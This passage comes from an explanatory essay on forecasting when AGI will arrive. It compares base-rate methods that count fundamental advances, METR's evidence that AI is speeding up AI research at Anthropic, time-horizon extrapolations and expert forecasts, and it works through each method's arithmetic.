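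The forecast is now mainly of historical interest. In December 2026, the calendar-year version has n = 70 and t = 10, which gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI by 2036. That chance has fallen from 4% during six years in which AI improved faster than ever, because the formula's only evidence is that AGI has not arrived. Davidson meant it as a starting point that other evidence would change. The method ignores how far existing systems are from AGI. Davidson noted in 2021 that this made AGI in the near term look too likely, but in 2026 it makes AGI look too unlikely.

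### The Median Group's count of insights

The Median Group's model, first published in 2018, deals more directly with fundamental advances. It takes a historical list of insights at least as significant as the LSTM and fits a straight line to their total since 1945. The user then guesses what share of the insights needed for AGI researchers have already found. If that share is s and finding them took T years at a steady pace, the rest will take

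T (1 − s)/s.

If we count 81 years of progress since 1945, guessing that we are 80% of the way to AGI puts it about 20 years away, while guessing 20% puts it 324 years away. The historical data determine only the elapsed time, T, so the forecast depends mostly on the guess.

Instead of guessing the total number of insights, a user can model it with a power law. If the exponent is a, the chance of AGI within t years is 1 − (1 + t/T)^(−a), which has the same form as Sevilla and Erdil's rule. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared this model with other forecasts available in 2022, though they did not all define advanced AI in the same way.

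| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group's insights | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Ajeya Cotra's comparison with the computing done by brains and evolution | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 28% | 60% | 89% |

Epoch AI's staff gave the insight model a weight of 3% among the models they reviewed. They noted that the straight line could overestimate future insights, because the easy ones may be gone, or underestimate them, because more people are now looking. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the model's own page, which says that computing power is expensive and finite, and that allocating it well won't be enough to keep AI improving. Since 2018, developers have bought far more computing power than before and continued to get better models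 from it, which goes against that assumption.

In 2022, the models based on past rates gave later dates than the other forecasts. Epoch AI suggests that the long tails of the rate-based models correspond to futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs, whereas Cotra's model extrapolates inputs that are already understood.

### Growing research effort

The rule also works when T and t measure some other exposure, such as research effort, instead of calendar years. Suppose research effort doubles every seven years and the number of advances is proportional to researcher-years. The field will then put in as much effort in the next 4.7 years as it did in the past nine, so the median wait for another advance as important as the transformer falls from 9 years to 4.7. The time by which such an advance has a 25% chance of arriving falls from 3 years to 1.8.

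If harder problems cancel out the extra effort, as Alexander thinks they usually do, the median returns to nine years. He makes an exception for AI because the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will increasingly do research themselves.

### AI that does research

METR measured the second effect in late 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

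The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis and drops to 1.4 if it includes other developers' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, so AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

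Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

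If the arrival rate of fundamental advances also doubled, each future year would bring as many advances, on average, as two years at the current rate. The chance of another advance within five years would change as follows.

| Advances counted | Old rate | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 36% | 53% |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 40% | 60% |
| Alexander's list from 2010 | 64% | 84% |
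| Alexander's list from 1967 | 33% | 54% |
| The coding rule | 29% | 47% |

Doubling the rate would halve every median wait, about the same effect as changing the list. If the old rate was one advance every seven years, the median wait for three advances would fall from 18.7 years to 9.4. Repeated doubling would have a much larger effect. If the rate doubled every year from now on, the median wait for another transformer would be 2.9 years.

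But benchmarks can improve faster without more fundamental advances. AI could speed up hundreds of small refinements, and Anthropic's index would rise in the same way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's other report from November, tested public models on research tasks, some of which require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing a research direction depends on similar judgement, which laboratories find hard to train because the results are slow and uncertain. However, Anthropic's unreleased models may do better than these public ones.

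In August 2026, METR looked at optimisation problems in which researchers compete to improve the best known solution. One team had reported in January that a simple model with very little computing power beat the record on all five problems it tried. METR expected such methods to have sped up progress on these problems, but found no overall acceleration. Improving efficiency in machine learning is a similar kind of problem, so a few AI successes there are not enough to establish that efficiency gains are arriving faster.

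### Whether compute limits the gain

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. If better algorithms normally supply half of overall progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If they normally supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

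Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With a fixed amount of compute, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

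In the same formula, the wait depends on how much experiments limit progress. If labour grows tenfold and fundamental advances depend only on thinking, the median wait for an advance comparable to the transformer falls from nine years to eleven months. Under Cotra's square-root rule for labour, the rate of advances rises by a factor of 3.2 and the wait falls to 2.8 years. If experiments are the only constraint, the wait stays at nine years.

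People who work on AI forecasts disagree about which case is closest. In a discussion of *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, one participant argues that machine-learning experiments are limited by computing power rather than programmers' time. Another replies that scaling up current methods could still have the same effect as making researchers work ten times as fast. Kwa, who also works at METR, questions whether faster programming speeds up research by as much, since the rest of a researcher's work still takes time. A commenter on Kwa's post says that product development teams can now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. If the same is true of new training methods, AI will greatly increase the number of experiments but barely change the arrival rate.

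### Extrapolating capabilities instead

Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from extrapolating the current progress of LLMs, not from counting ideas. If scaling leads to AGI, the extrapolation should work. If it doesn't, he expects a replacement to start where LLMs stop and improve at about the same rate.

The trend forecasters use most often is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kinniment and colleagues find that the horizon, based mostly on software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that pace it grows tenfold a year, compared with about threefold at the older pace of doubling every seven months. To turn the trend into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to choose how long a task an AGI should be able to complete.

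| Length of task required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 2.9 years | 5.6 years |

A hundredfold difference in the threshold changes the date by only two to four years, so this method is much less sensitive to arbitrary choices than counting advances. It also has far more data, since every new model adds a point. Its weakness is the inference from performance on METR's tasks to AGI. Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, and a model that could complete a ten-year programming project might still be poor at judging which research to pursue.

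These trends already include the effects of past advances, even though nobody counts the advances themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, sped up after the first reasoning models appeared. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. An extrapolation made just before reasoning models appeared would have been too low on the first three. A new idea can therefore change the slope of a trend, and a forecaster who extrapolates assumes that future ideas will arrive about as often, and have about as much effect, as those in the period the trend covers.

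The slope can also change without a new idea. The 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* uses the tenfold yearly growth to support a median of three years to AGI. But it predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer expand faster than the rest of the budget.

A forecast by Cotra shows how hard it is to judge such extrapolations even over a single year. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66 hours), and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is close to her original median, but they also changed the set of tasks, so the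 two numbers are not strictly comparable.

### Current forecasts

Most current forecasts give much shorter timelines than those based on counting. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, while Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 8%. The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In early 2026 one of its forecasters moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts how forecasting models gradually added the effect of AI on research. Cotra's 2020 model converted better algorithms into an equivalent amount of computing power. Later models, including one by Davidson, divided research into many tasks and estimated when AI would take over each share of them. These models treat new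 ideas as a smooth increase in efficiency rather than as separate events that can be counted.

Experts outside the leading laboratories have tended to expect slower progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, a year after the panel's report. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but if an event has a 60% chance of happening within fifteen years and the rate is constant, it has only a 6% chance of happening in the first year.

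A forecaster who is unsure whether AGI needs another advance can combine the two methods. Let p be the probability that current methods are enough, F(t) the chance of AGI within t years if they are, and G(t) the chance if they are not. Then

P(AGI within t years) = p × F(t) + (1 − p) × G(t).

In this example, there is a 50% chance that current methods are enough for AGI (p), and if they are, trends imply a 70% chance of AGI within five years (F(5)). If they are not, AGI needs one advance as large as the transformer, which nobody has found yet and which will take two years to develop. That advance must appear within three years for AGI to arrive within five. Lindy's law gives this a 25% chance (G(5)), so the combined forecast is 47.5%. Doubling the arrival rate raises G(5) to 40% and the forecast to 55%. If instead only one in three such advances would be enough, G(5) drops to 10% and the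 forecast to 40%. Raising p to 80%, with the other original assumptions unchanged, gives a forecast of 61%. Over a period as short as five years, whether current methods are enough can therefore matter more than how often new ones arrive.
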